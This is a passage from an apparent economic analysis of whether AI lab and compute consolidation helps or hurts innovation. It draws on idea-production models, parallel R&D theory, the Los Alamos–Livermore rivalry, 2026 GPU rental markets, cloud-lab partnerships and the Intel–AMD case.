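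The argument that competing labs overspend on research depends heavily on the winner taking everything, which has not happened in AI so far. Several labs sell models of similar quality, and a lab that comes second with a new method can still earn a lot from it. Loury's result would apply better if labs came to believe that the first to automate AI research would stay ahead permanently.

### How much researchers overlap

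Growth economists describe research with an idea production function:

new ideas = d × L^s × A^f

L is research effort, A is existing knowledge, and d is a constant. The exponent f measures how existing knowledge affects the search for more. The exponent s measures how much a larger effort at any one time raises output, and a value below 1 means researchers partly repeat each other's work. If s is 1, doubling the effort doubles the number of new ideas. If s is 0.5, doubling the effort multiplies the number of new ideas by 2^0.5, or about 1.41.

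*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies this function to AI. In the paper, A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a developer needs half the training compute to reach the same performance. By one simple measure, it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

A company that builds a second identical factory gets twice the goods, but a second copy of the same algorithm is worth nothing extra, as Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*.

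*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) tabulates earlier estimates of s for whole countries and industries. They range from 0.10 to 0.85, with most below 0.5. Doubling research effort yields 7% more ideas at the bottom of that range and 80% more at the top. Some of these studies count patents, which are a poor measure of ideas. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combines many such estimates, and its results point to fairly strong diminishing returns.

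Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) explain in *Estimating Idea Production* why nobody has a precise figure. Research effort and knowledge usually grow together, so it is hard to tell whether progress slowed because researchers overlapped or because the remaining ideas were harder to find. The two have a correlation of 0.974 in American data for 1948 to 2014. Those 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for separating the two effects. Their best estimate of s for the American economy is 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82, so the data are consistent with a very wide range of values.

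The ratio s ÷ (1 − f) is easier to estimate, because it is roughly the growth rate of knowledge divided by the growth rate of research effort. AI forecasters therefore tend to take the ratio from data and choose s by judgement. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effects on the economy, uses a ratio of 1.25 for software and sets s at 0.4, which makes 1 − f equal to 0.32. Another of its calculations sets s at 0.14. The model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has separate exponents for human labour and compute, so adding researchers and adding chips can each have diminishing returns.

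Trammell thinks even these models overstate how much very large research teams can speed up progress. With a fixed exponent, adding enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. But no number of engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to build and test one improvement before starting on the next. AI research has the same limit, since each step of a training run needs the result of the step before.

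A low s is not by itself a reason to merge labs, though it is often taken as one. The exponent covers all overlap, including between colleagues in the same building, and a merger leaves the total number of researchers unchanged. Suppose there are five equal labs and s is 0.5. Together they find 5^0.5, or 2.24, times as many different ideas as one of them would alone. A merger that improved coordination enough to raise s to 0.6 would increase this to 2.63, a gain of 17%, while one that worsened coordination and lowered s to 0.4 would reduce it to 1.90, a loss of 15%.

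Ending secrecy could bring a larger gain. If nothing spread between the five labs, each could build only on its own ideas, while a merged lab would have 2.24 times as many. The gain shrinks as more methods spread between labs even without a merger. The companies could also share research without merging, as American chipmakers did through the SEMATECH consortium, which seems to have reduced its members' research spending.

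### The case for several approaches

Researchers often do not know beforehand which attempt will work, so repeated attempts can be worthwhile even if they are counted as a loss when research is measured by the number of ideas. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, analysed this problem for the American air force, which sometimes paid for several competing designs of the same system. He concluded that parallel development makes most sense when the advance is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system.

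Suppose four independent approaches each have a 30% chance of success. The chance that all four fail is 0.7⁴, or 24%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 76%. If spending the whole budget on one approach would raise its chance only from 30% to 40%, spreading the money gives a far better chance of success.

That comparison assumes that the approaches fail for unrelated reasons. If all four rely on the same mistaken assumption, they fail together. Let c be the probability that the four share one fate, with all succeeding or all failing, and suppose they are otherwise independent. Then

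chance of at least one success = c × 30% + (1 − c) × 76%

In this simple model, c is also the correlation between any two of the approaches.

| Correlation | At least one of four succeeds | One approach with the whole budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 40% |
| 0.25 | 64% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 41% | 40% |
| 1 | 30% | 40% |

The four approaches keep their advantage until the correlation reaches about 0.78, so even moderately different approaches are worth having. But four labs that train similar models on similar data may provide much less insurance than four labs with unrelated approaches would.

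Each further approach also adds less to the chance of success. If each independently has a 30% chance of succeeding, the first adds 30 percentage points, the second 21, the third about 15 and the fourth about 10. If success is worth $100 million and each approach costs $12 million, the third is worth paying for and the fourth is not. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) finds that funding more approaches is worthwhile when the benefits are larger and when each approach is less likely to succeed.

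The 40% figure fits a problem that needs a new idea, where extra money helps only a little. If the main obstacle is scale, quadrupling the budget might raise the chance of success from 30% to 80%, and concentrating the money would then work better than even four fully independent attempts. AI has both kinds of problem. A lab can test a new training method on a small model, but if four labs each have only a quarter of the chips needed to train a very large model, none of them can do so.

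Nelson's emphasis on cheap prototypes suggests a compromise. A developer can try several methods at small scale, drop the weaker ones as results come in, and use most of the compute on the best. A merged lab could do this just as well as separate labs if it let enough different methods reach testing.

### Whether one organisation can keep rival teams

A single organisation can run parallel teams. Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, worked on two designs at once during the Second World War. But a team's work is at risk when the people in charge lose faith in its approach.

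Sah and Stiglitz (1984), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, studied organisations whose decision-makers sometimes reject good projects and approve bad ones. In what they call a hierarchy, a project has to pass two reviewers in turn. In a polyarchy, a project that one reviewer rejects can go to another, much as a researcher can take a rejected idea to a different lab. If each reviewer approves a project with probability p, the chance that it goes ahead is

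hierarchy: p × p = p²

polyarchy: p + (1 − p) × p = p × (2 − p)

Sah and Stiglitz show in *Human fallibility and economic organization* (1985) that hierarchies reject more good projects and polyarchies accept more bad ones. Suppose 20 of 100 proposals are good. Each reviewer approves 70% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones, and each good project that goes ahead is worth 10 units.

| | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved | Total value if a bad project costs 1 | Total value if a bad project costs 10 |
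|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | 9.8 of 20 | 7.2 of 80 | 91 | 26 |
| Polyarchy | 18.2 of 20 | 40.8 of 80 | 141 | −226 |

With these numbers, the polyarchy does better as long as a bad project loses less than 2.5 units, a quarter of what a good one is worth. A failed experiment usually uses up some compute and a few weeks, while a successful one can improve every later model, so separate labs probably suit the search for new methods. But the harm from releasing a dangerous model could far exceed the benefit of releasing a good one, so it is safer to require several people to agree on a release than to let independent labs each go ahead alone.

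Sah and Stiglitz consider the conditions that favour polyarchies more plausible in general. A merged lab could copy a polyarchy by giving several managers their own budgets and letting any one of them approve a project. It could also leave the decision to a committee and adjust how many votes a project needs. Sah and Stiglitz's *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988) finds that requiring more votes lets through fewer bad projects but blocks more good ones.

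The formulas assume that reviewers make independent mistakes. A single organisation is at a disadvantage here because managers who see the same internal results and depend on the same boss for promotion will often reject the same ideas. Replacing human researchers with AI could make the problem worse. Trammell observes that copies of one AI model have highly correlated biases, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. He expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI researchers more varied, but they would have to invest in it.

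Separate companies do not guarantee variety either. *The simple economics of research portfolios* notes that many approaches to a scientific problem are public knowledge. Competitors may then all choose the most promising one, because each wants the prize and none is rewarded for exploring an alternative. A central director could assign a different approach to each team. A merged lab may therefore start with a more varied set of projects, but it may also be more likely to cancel those its leaders come to dislike.

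### Los Alamos and Livermore

The American government tried to combine central funding with independent teams when it set up a second nuclear weapons laboratory. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, sooner than Western experts expected. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2022), the physicists Ernest Lawrence and Edward Teller argued for a laboratory to supplement Los Alamos because work on the hydrogen bomb needed to go faster. The new laboratory opened in Livermore, California, in September 1952.

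Teller and others thought that Los Alamos was doing too little on the hydrogen bomb. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) says that a second team, at Livermore, was also meant to reduce the risk of groupthink and blind spots. Livermore was to work on designs that deliberately differed from those of Los Alamos. *Warhead politics*, a thesis on the laboratories' joint history, describes an informal rule against duplicating each other's work. The government was therefore paying mainly for a different approach to weapon design.

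Livermore's early designs failed in tests in 1953 and 1954, which delighted colleagues at Los Alamos, according to Bartman's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory* (2023). Its designs began to succeed in 1955. The following year Teller promised the navy a one-megaton warhead small enough for a submarine's missile within five years. The warhead would have to be less than a tenth the size of any existing weapon of that power. In 1960 the navy deployed the first Polaris missiles, which carried a small, powerful warhead from Livermore.

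A central manager looking to cut duplication might well have closed Livermore after its first failures. It survived partly because it was meant to be different. The laboratories held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War. The National Academies credit the rivalry with much smaller and lighter warheads and with safety improvements, including an explosive less likely to go off by accident. When a test failed, the laboratories shared the results to find the fault, so that they could avoid repeating each other's mistakes.

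This is good evidence that a second team can find things the first one misses, but it doesn't show whether the second team was worth the money. Nobody knows what Los Alamos would have achieved with both budgets. Much of the praise comes from the laboratories and from people with long experience of weapons work. The rivalry also helped produce more capable nuclear weapons, which was a success by the military's standards but not necessarily by anyone else's.

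During the Cold War, the Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories seldom formally reviewed each other's work, because a test explosion would show whether a design worked. In one exception, Los Alamos scientists showed that Livermore's concept for an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear bomb was infeasible. After the United States stopped nuclear tests in 1992, each laboratory relied much more on the other to critique its work.

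In 1996 and 1997, separate teams from Los Alamos and Livermore examined the same warhead, the W76, in depth. In 2001 Livermore took on refurbishing a warhead that Los Alamos had designed, and Los Alamos then reviewed Livermore's changes. A 2003 law required red teams to challenge each laboratory's assessment of its own weapons. These teams include members from both laboratories and from Sandia, which designs the non-nuclear parts. Since 2008, the director of each laboratory has also been able to request an independent assessment from a team at the other, which uses its own methods and computer models.

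The laboratories have combined their computing power but not their research. Bartman reports that Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia each got a third of the time on Sierra, a supercomputer at Livermore. Livermore and Los Alamos kept their simulation programs separate so that they could compare results. Scientists have more reason to trust an answer when two programs with different assumptions agree on it. If the programs disagree, the scientists look for the cause, which has settled some long-standing differences about how plutonium behaves. AI labs could similarly share chips and keep separate research teams.

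The arrangement also has problems. In a later competition to design a replacement warhead, each team criticised the other's design at a large meeting in front of government officials. This improved both designs but left lasting resentment, and Congress cancelled the programme before either team had built a prototype. The National Academies also warn that the two laboratories may lose the independence that makes their reviews useful as staff move between them and they share more of their methods.

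Washington Monthly reports that some members of a task force on the nuclear weapons complex privately supported merging Los Alamos and Livermore, which would almost certainly have meant closing Livermore. The government would have saved money on scientists and security, but it would have lost the people best able to find fault with Los Alamos.

### What is worth repeating in AI safety

The same distinction applies to AI safety research. Labs run safety evaluations to check whether a model can do dangerous things or behaves deceptively. If each team of evaluators has a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw, two independent teams will both miss it 4% of the time. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both miss it rises to 12%, by the same formula as for the four research approaches. A second evaluation is therefore worth much more when the team uses different tests rather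 than repeating the first team's.

An outsider can provide some of that difference. At Sandia, several in-house reviews missed a mathematical error in a safety system for nuclear weapons. A reviewer from Britain's weapons laboratory, who had not worked on weapons systems, found it, and the air force made changes as a result.

Repeating a routine training run is mostly wasteful, because a second lab that trains a similar model by a known method uses a great deal of compute and learns little that the first lab did not know. The second model may still have commercial value, and a surprising result may be worth repeating, but neither justifies every lab repeating every run.

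Avoiding these runs would probably save only a small share of the labs' research compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If five equal labs each divided their compute this way and replaced five similar final runs with one, they would save four-fifths of that 10%, or 8% of their combined research compute. Most of the rest goes to experiments, and nobody outside the labs knows how many of those are duplicates. A merged lab might also use the saved compute for a larger final run.

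A merged project could therefore stop repeating training runs and still pay independent teams to evaluate its models. The weapons laboratories' experience suggests that it matters who receives the evaluators' findings. When a laboratory director asks the other laboratory for an assessment, the results go only to that director, and no funding depends on them. The National Academies think this makes the exchanges more constructive. But the director can also ignore the findings, and the air force and navy have sometimes declined to make changes reviewers recommended. An AI developer eager to release a model would have a stronger motive to ignore a warning, so its evaluators would need to report to someone outside the project as well.

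## Prices, access and the incentive to innovate

Independent evaluators, most universities and most small AI companies own few chips, so they have to rent them in a market where a few cloud companies own most of the supply and the frontier labs are the biggest customers. Concentration can raise the price these renters pay or leave them without chips at all. It can also change how hard the owners try to improve what they sell.

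### Rental prices in 2026

The price of renting an H100 chip on a one-year contract rose from about $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), which draws on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. For a research group that needs 64 of these chips, the yearly bill would have risen from about $950,000 to $1.3 million. Epoch AI estimates that rental prices rose about 30% in early 2026 and considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause, since both were signing very large contracts at the time.

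Most analysts had expected the opposite. Newer chips do the same work more cheaply, so the H100 should have lost value.

Data for the rest of the year are patchier. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports figures published in October by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) tracks the prices that 75 providers post online, but the mix of listings changes from month to month.

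| Chip and source | Period | Change in rental price |
|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract (SemiAnalysis) | October 2025 to March 2026 | +38% |
| H100 (Andreessen Horowitz) | January to October 2026 | +35% |
| B200, a newer Nvidia chip (Andreessen Horowitz) | January to October 2026 | +120% |
| H200 (Andreessen Horowitz) | January to October 2026 | +160% |
| Chips released since 2024 (Sarı) | October 2024 to November 2026 | +157% |
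| Chips released 2020 to 2023 (Sarı) | October 2024 to November 2026 | +19% |
| Older chips (Sarı) | October 2024 to November 2026 | −40% |

Prices would have risen even with a thousand small owners, because demand grew faster than supply. An owner with market power raises prices by holding capacity back, and there is little sign that owners did this. By the spring, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Costs were also rising. Contract prices for some types of memory were four to five times those of a year earlier, and server makers raised prices by more than the extra cost of the memory. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden surplus. Sellers who controlled prices would probably not have let them fall within weeks.

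Concentration among buyers seems to have mattered more. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and its compute spending is growing fourfold a year. A university that wants 64 chips has to compete for them with buyers of this size.

### Who gets chips in a shortage

Price indexes understate how hard it is for small customers to get chips, because they leave out anyone who cannot find a chip at any price. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the providers it asked had sold out completely. SemiAnalysis also helps to arrange rentals, so it knows the market well but has a commercial interest in it. Providers rarely change their prices for chips rented by the hour, so a shortage of these chips mostly leads to them selling out rather than to higher prices.

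Labs instead sign four- or five-year contracts for 50 or 100 megawatts each, about 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. In 2026 they also signed shorter contracts to add to their supply, and renewed the leases on their old H100s, so those chips did not return to the market. Cloud companies could choose their customers, and some demanded over 20% of the price in advance or refused to rent out just one server.

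The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* describes the same divide among hardware buyers. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a chip for workstations and small servers, cost about $8,565 when it launched in March 2025 and now lists at $16,000. Large technology companies can secure supplies through long-term agreements, while start-ups and small cloud companies have less bargaining power.

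Universities often depend on credits from cloud companies. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) acknowledges that these credits fund work researchers could not otherwise afford, but warns that they may steer research towards topics that suit the donor's platform. His article is a literature review and does not measure this effect. The worry is most serious for anyone checking a frontier lab's claims, because they may need chips from that lab's investors.

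### Suppliers that compete with their customers

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent chips to the leading independent labs, own shares in them and sell rival models. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used its legal powers to obtain internal documents on three of these partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google with Anthropic. According to the FTC, the cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in the two labs by the time it published its staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

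Squire Patton Boggs' *FTC report on AI sector illuminates future enforcement* lists the main terms of the partnerships between cloud companies and AI labs. The cloud companies received shares in the labs and in their revenue, along with some consultation, control and exclusivity rights. The labs had to spend large sums on their investors' clouds, so part of the investment came back as sales. In return, the labs got compute at a discount. Some cloud companies also received technical and financial information about the labs, which is valuable to a competitor. The FTC warned that such partnerships could affect other developers' access to compute and engineers. FTC staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

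A cloud company could use its position to cut off a lab that competes with it. For every $100 of chip time it withholds, this pays if

d × v > m + e × p

where m is the profit it loses on the rental, e is its share in the lab, and p is the profit the lab would have made with those chips. On the other side, d is the fraction of the lab's customers who would move to the cloud company's own model, and v is what it would earn if all of them did. Suppose m is $30, e is 10%, p is $20 and v is $60. The right-hand side is then $32, and cutting the lab off pays only if more than 53% of its customers would switch to the supplier.

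In a shortage, though, another customer will rent the same chips at the same price. The supplier then loses nothing on the rental, so m falls to zero and the threshold drops from 53% to about 3%. The threat is therefore greatest when a lab would struggle to find chips elsewhere. A merger between labs would increase the threat, because customers with fewer alternatives are more likely to end up using the supplier's own model.

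Google, Amazon and SpaceX all kept renting chips to Anthropic through the 2026 shortage. Long contracts, large shareholdings and the fear of scaring off other customers, which the formula leaves out, all discourage suppliers from cutting Anthropic off. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX can be ended at short notice, so it gives Anthropic much less protection than a five-year contract would.

A supplier can also charge a rival more instead of cutting it off. In its *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025), Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Amazon and Google can pay more for Microsoft business software to offer on their clouds than Microsoft charges some of its own cloud customers.

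### Findings of the competition authorities

The CMA concluded that competition in cloud services was not working well. Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40% of the market for basic cloud infrastructure in Britain and the European Economic Area, and Google had 5 to 10%. Amazon and Microsoft had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years. Fewer than 1% of customers changed provider in a year, partly because providers charged fees to move data out and because their services worked differently. As an illustration, the CMA calculated that prices 5% too high would cost British customers about £500 million a year. It did not find that prices were 5% too high, and some had fallen.

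These findings are mostly about ordinary computing. The CMA treated AI chips as a separate service used by a few customers, mainly model developers, and thought AI had not yet changed competition between clouds much.

A year later the European Commission saw a larger role for AI. Its *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) called Amazon's and Microsoft's AI tools and partnerships a decisive factor in customers' choice of cloud. The Commission proposed designating both clouds as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, which limits how large platforms can favour their own services. Amazon replied that it faces healthy competition and that European customers have more choice and lower prices than ever, according to ITPro's *AWS says cloud market gatekeeper designation risks 'deterring European investment and innovation'*.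 On 30 November, CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* reported that a final decision to designate them was due within weeks.

American regulators have gone no further on the partnerships. The FTC opened a new investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, but it concerns risks to consumers (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

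### Does a monopolist innovate less?

High prices and poor access might be worth accepting if concentration produced better chips and models. Economists have argued about this since the 1940s.

Kenneth Arrow gave the classic argument against monopoly in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). A monopolist gains less than a newcomer from inventing a better product, because the new product's profit partly replaces the profit the monopolist already earns from the old one.

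Suppose a unit of some AI service costs $6 to supply, and customers buy 10 − P billion units at a price of P dollars. A monopolist maximizes profit by charging $8, selling 2 billion units at a profit of $2 each, or $4 billion. If an invention cuts the cost to $2, the monopolist's best price falls to $6, and it sells 4 billion units at a profit of $4 each, or $16 billion. In a competitive market, the price before the invention would have been $6, equal to cost, and no supplier would have made a profit. A newcomer with sole rights to the invention could take the whole market by charging just under $6, and would also earn about $16 billion.

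| Who is deciding whether to invent | Profit if it doesn't | Profit if it does | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure monopolist | $4 billion | $16 billion | $12 billion |
| Newcomer to a competitive market | 0 | $16 billion | $16 billion |
| Monopolist whose rival will otherwise invent it | 0 | $16 billion | $16 billion |

The last row shows how much Arrow's argument depends on the monopolist feeling safe from rivals. If a rival is about to make the invention, the monopolist stands to lose its old profit anyway, so it has as much reason to invent as the newcomer. Nvidia has a huge share of the market but still releases new chips quickly, while Google, Amazon and AMD design alternatives. A national AI project with no domestic rivals would lack that pressure unless it feared a foreign rival.

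Joseph Schumpeter took the other side in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942). He thought that large firms could pay for research out of their profits and were better placed to keep the returns. Large firms also spread the cost of research over more units. An improvement that saves $1 a unit is worth $4 billion to a firm that sells 4 billion units and $1 billion to a firm that sells 1 billion, though the research costs both the same.

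There is some support for Schumpeter's argument in AI. The $20 billion that went into OpenAI and Anthropic came from companies with very profitable older businesses, including Microsoft and Amazon, the two cloud companies that the CMA found were earning unusually high returns. The hyperscalers now spend most of their operating profits on chips and data centres, according to Epoch AI. But in this case, profits from a concentrated market paid for competition between AI labs. The money would have been less useful to customers if Microsoft and Amazon had spent it on one joint lab.

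Philippe Aghion and colleagues combined the two arguments in *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* (2005). In their model, two firms are either level with each other or one step apart. Suppose level firms earn $3 billion each, a leader earns $8 billion and a laggard earns nothing. A level firm gains $5 billion by pulling ahead, and a laggard gains $3 billion by catching up. If fiercer competition between level firms cuts their profits to $1 billion each, pulling ahead is worth $7 billion and catching up only $1 billion. Level firms then do more research, as Arrow's argument suggests, while laggards do less, which is closer to Schumpeter's view.

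Aghion and colleagues studied the patents and profit margins of 311 British companies between 1973 and 1994 and found that innovation was highest at intermediate levels of competition. Where competition is weak, firms have little reason to pull ahead, so rivals in most industries stay level with each other, and more competition raises innovation. Where competition is already fierce, most industries have a leader and a discouraged laggard, and more competition lowers innovation. But when Aamir Hashmi (2013) repeated the analysis with American data, he found that innovation fell slightly as competition increased.

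The leading AI labs look much more like the level firms, with models of similar quality and frequent changes at the top. By this theory, merging them would weaken their reason to pull ahead. But the theory depends on two conditions that AI may not meet. The first is that a leader can never get more than one step ahead, which would stop being true if AI began to do most AI research and the first lab to reach that point kept accelerating. The second is that a laggard can catch up by doing research. Google could do that with Gemini 4 Argon because it had millions of chips. A lab that has good ideas but can't rent chips drops out of the race, however much it would gain by winning, so access to compute may matter more for innovation than the number of companies that own it.

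### State-backed firms

None of these models fits a company whose government wants it to survive. The economist János Kornai described such firms as having a soft budget constraint, meaning they expect the state to cover their losses. They can pay for research that won't earn anything for ten years, but they can also stick with a bad product for as long.

China gives its chip designers customers as well as money. In November 2025 Reuters reported that the government had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel orders for them. The 80% rule planned for the national computing network would extend the policy.

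Such a rule works like a tax on whoever needs the chips. If a domestic chip does 60% as much work per yuan as Nvidia's (an assumed figure), a data centre that costs 10 billion yuan under the rule does only as much work as one that would cost 6 billion without it. In exchange, Huawei and its competitors get the orders and bug reports they need to improve. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes this as a choice between faster progress in models now and more resilience to sanctions later. By mid-2025, developers had trained fewer than ten models on Huawei hardware. RAND also calls the state's allocation of chips wasteful and attributes most of the growth in Chinese AI to private companies.

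Huawei and Baidu together hold over 70% of the Chinese market for cloud services that run on Chinese-designed chips, according to a Frost & Sullivan study cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's GPU cloud consolidates around Baidu and Huawei*. The figure excludes clouds that run on Nvidia chips, which Chinese companies still prefer when they can get them, so it overstates the pair's hold on Chinese AI as a whole. But every rule that favours buying domestic chips makes the market for clouds that run on them more important.

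Newer chip designers such as Moore Threads and MetaX need large clouds to install their products and make the software work, but two of the most important potential customers, Huawei and Baidu, are also their competitors. This is much the same conflict that Anthropic has with Google, though the newcomers may find it harder than Anthropic would to get help from a regulator, because the Chinese state cares more about self-sufficiency than about competition. However, the rules guarantee sales for Chinese chips in general, not just Huawei's. As long as several designers compete for those sales, none is in the position of Arrow's secure monopolist.

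State money has also reached model developers. Alvin Wang Graylin reports for the Asia Society Policy Institute that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and has no conventional business model. He attributes its valuation to its standing as a national champion and to an expectation that the state will underwrite it. This soft budget benefits outsiders for now, because DeepSeek gives its models away and intends to continue.

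A state owner may change its policies for reasons unrelated to customers. In July 2026, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models. Lab leaders told Graylin that they had felt no pressure to stop releasing weights. He also found that central and local governments wanted shares in start-ups, and that companies planning to do business abroad often resisted because foreign customers distrust state ownership.

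### Wider access without a break-up

Governments can give more people access to compute without breaking up the companies that own it. The most direct way is to buy chips for researchers. Britain opened Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol in 2025, with 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as fast as an H100. In the United States, the National Science Foundation's pilot of a National AI Research Resource has given computing time to several hundred projects since 2024, partly with capacity donated by Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and other companies. China's local governments give start-ups vouchers that pay for part of their computing bills.

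These programmes let academics study open-weight models and test new methods at small scale, which they could not do with only a few chips of their own. They don't bring anyone close to the frontier. Isambard-AI has less than half a per cent of the computing power Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, and its users have to share it.

The European Union has tried something bigger with its AI gigafactories, which are meant to be very large computing centres with public and private funding. By June 2025, the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest. That same month, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips. By December, Abilene was running about 100,000 of them, while the Commission was still preparing its formal call for proposals. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that nobody had started building a gigafactory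 by June 2026, more than a year after the announcement.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose that democracies pool their land, electricity, capital and supply chains. They modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries and found that speed matters more than electricity prices or tax breaks. Each year of delay costs an American site about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value. A typical project takes 24 months in the United States and 42 in Germany. They recommend faster permits and grid connections over subsidies, which is sensible advice for governments that have so far focused more on programmes than on planning law. The proposed coalition would spread data centres over more countries but not necessarily over more owners, because American hyperscalers might well build most of them.

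Access duties have produced modest results. The CMA accepted voluntary commitments from Amazon and Microsoft instead of opening a formal investigation of their clouds, according to Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments to address cloud market*. By October 2026 both companies had dropped their data transfer fees for customers who switch provider and had begun to connect their data centres with rivals, starting with Google, according to The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft's business software grip*. The CMA said that barriers remained and kept the option of a formal investigation. It also proposed to designate Microsoft's business software for special regulation and will examine, among other questions, whether customers can freely choose where to run it. In the European Union, further changes under the Data Act, which covers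 switching between clouds, take effect in January 2027, according to TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*.

These measures make it easier to leave a provider, but in a shortage every other provider may have sold out. The measures also don't require a cloud company to reserve some of its AI chips for small customers or to offer them the terms it gives a frontier lab. A regulator could require this, but if it set the price too low, owners would have less reason to build capacity and the shortage would last longer.

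### The case for big owners

Large owners and large contracts also increase the supply of computing power. A small cloud company with a five-year contract from an AI lab can use it to get a bank loan for a data centre. Sometimes a hyperscaler signs the contract instead and rents the chips to the lab, which makes the loan cheaper because the bank trusts the hyperscaler to pay. Without those commitments, fewer companies would have risked building, and small customers would compete for a smaller stock of chips. The CMA accepts that large clouds have lower average costs, and that their investment can benefit customers even as it deters new entrants.

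Model prices have also fallen sharply despite the concentration of hardware. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 reports that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents by October 2024. That drop is for a fixed level of quality. People who want the best model have not seen comparable savings, and models that reason at length use many more tokens per answer.

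A monopolist also passes on some of its savings, so falling prices do not show that concentration is harmless. In the example above, the monopolist cut its price by $2 when its cost fell by $4. If several suppliers had been able to use the invention, competition would have lowered the price by the full $4. In AI, competition among several labs and a steady supply of open-weight models have probably forced sellers to pass on much more than half of their savings, even though nearly all of these sellers use chips from a few designers. A merger of labs would therefore be a greater risk to customers than the same labs renting computing power from one very large provider, as long as that provider keeps renting to all of them.

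## What consolidation did in other industries

In theory, a merger can speed up innovation or slow it down, so we need evidence to tell how large each effect is. Economists have studied several industries in which many firms became few, and others in which competitors pooled their research or had to share their patents. Three of the cases concern computer hardware, and in two others a government tried to steer the consolidation.

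To measure what a merger did, researchers must estimate what would have happened without it. Sometimes they can compare the companies or markets it affected with similar ones it didn't. When a whole industry consolidates, they have little to compare it with, so they build a structural model. This is a set of equations for how firms decide on prices, research spending and entry, and how customers choose what to buy. Researchers fit the equations to the industry's history, then run the model with a different number of firms. The results can look precise but be wrong if real firms would have behaved differently.

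### Intel with and without AMD

*Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) uses a structural model to estimate what Intel would have done with the market for personal computer processors to itself. Intel and its rival AMD sold about 95% of these processors. The industry suits the question because standard speed tests measure innovation directly, whereas most studies rely on patent counts. The paper uses quarterly data on prices, speeds, production costs and sales from 1993 to 2004, along with surveys of which processors people already owned.

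Even a monopolist in processors has to compete with its own past products, because processors don't wear out. In 2004, 82% of computer purchases replaced an older machine. Once a company has sold a processor to nearly everyone, it can sell them another only by making a much better one.

| Market | Improvements to the best chip per quarter | Industry research spending per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Intel and AMD | 0.599 | $830 million |
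| Intel alone | 0.624 | $1,672 million |
| Best outcome for society | 0.869 | $6,672 million |

Without AMD, innovation would have been 4.2% faster, putting processors about five months ahead after ten years. Intel would have spent twice as much on research as the two companies did together, because it would have kept more of what customers paid for each upgrade.

Consumers would still have been worse off by $12 billion a year, because 50% higher prices would have outweighed the benefit of faster chips. Intel's extra profits would have slightly exceeded that loss, so the total benefit to society would have been about 1% higher, with a larger share going to Intel.

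A rival as strong as Intel would have slowed innovation further, to 0.501 improvements a quarter, because a price war would have left little profit to spend on research. Goettler and Gordon also simulated shutting AMD out of part of the market. AMD had accused Intel of doing this, and Intel paid $1.25 billion to settle in 2009. Innovation was highest when AMD was shut out of half the market, and consumers did best when it was shut out of 40%. The gains to consumers were small, but they suggest that a weak competitor can be better for consumers than a strong one.

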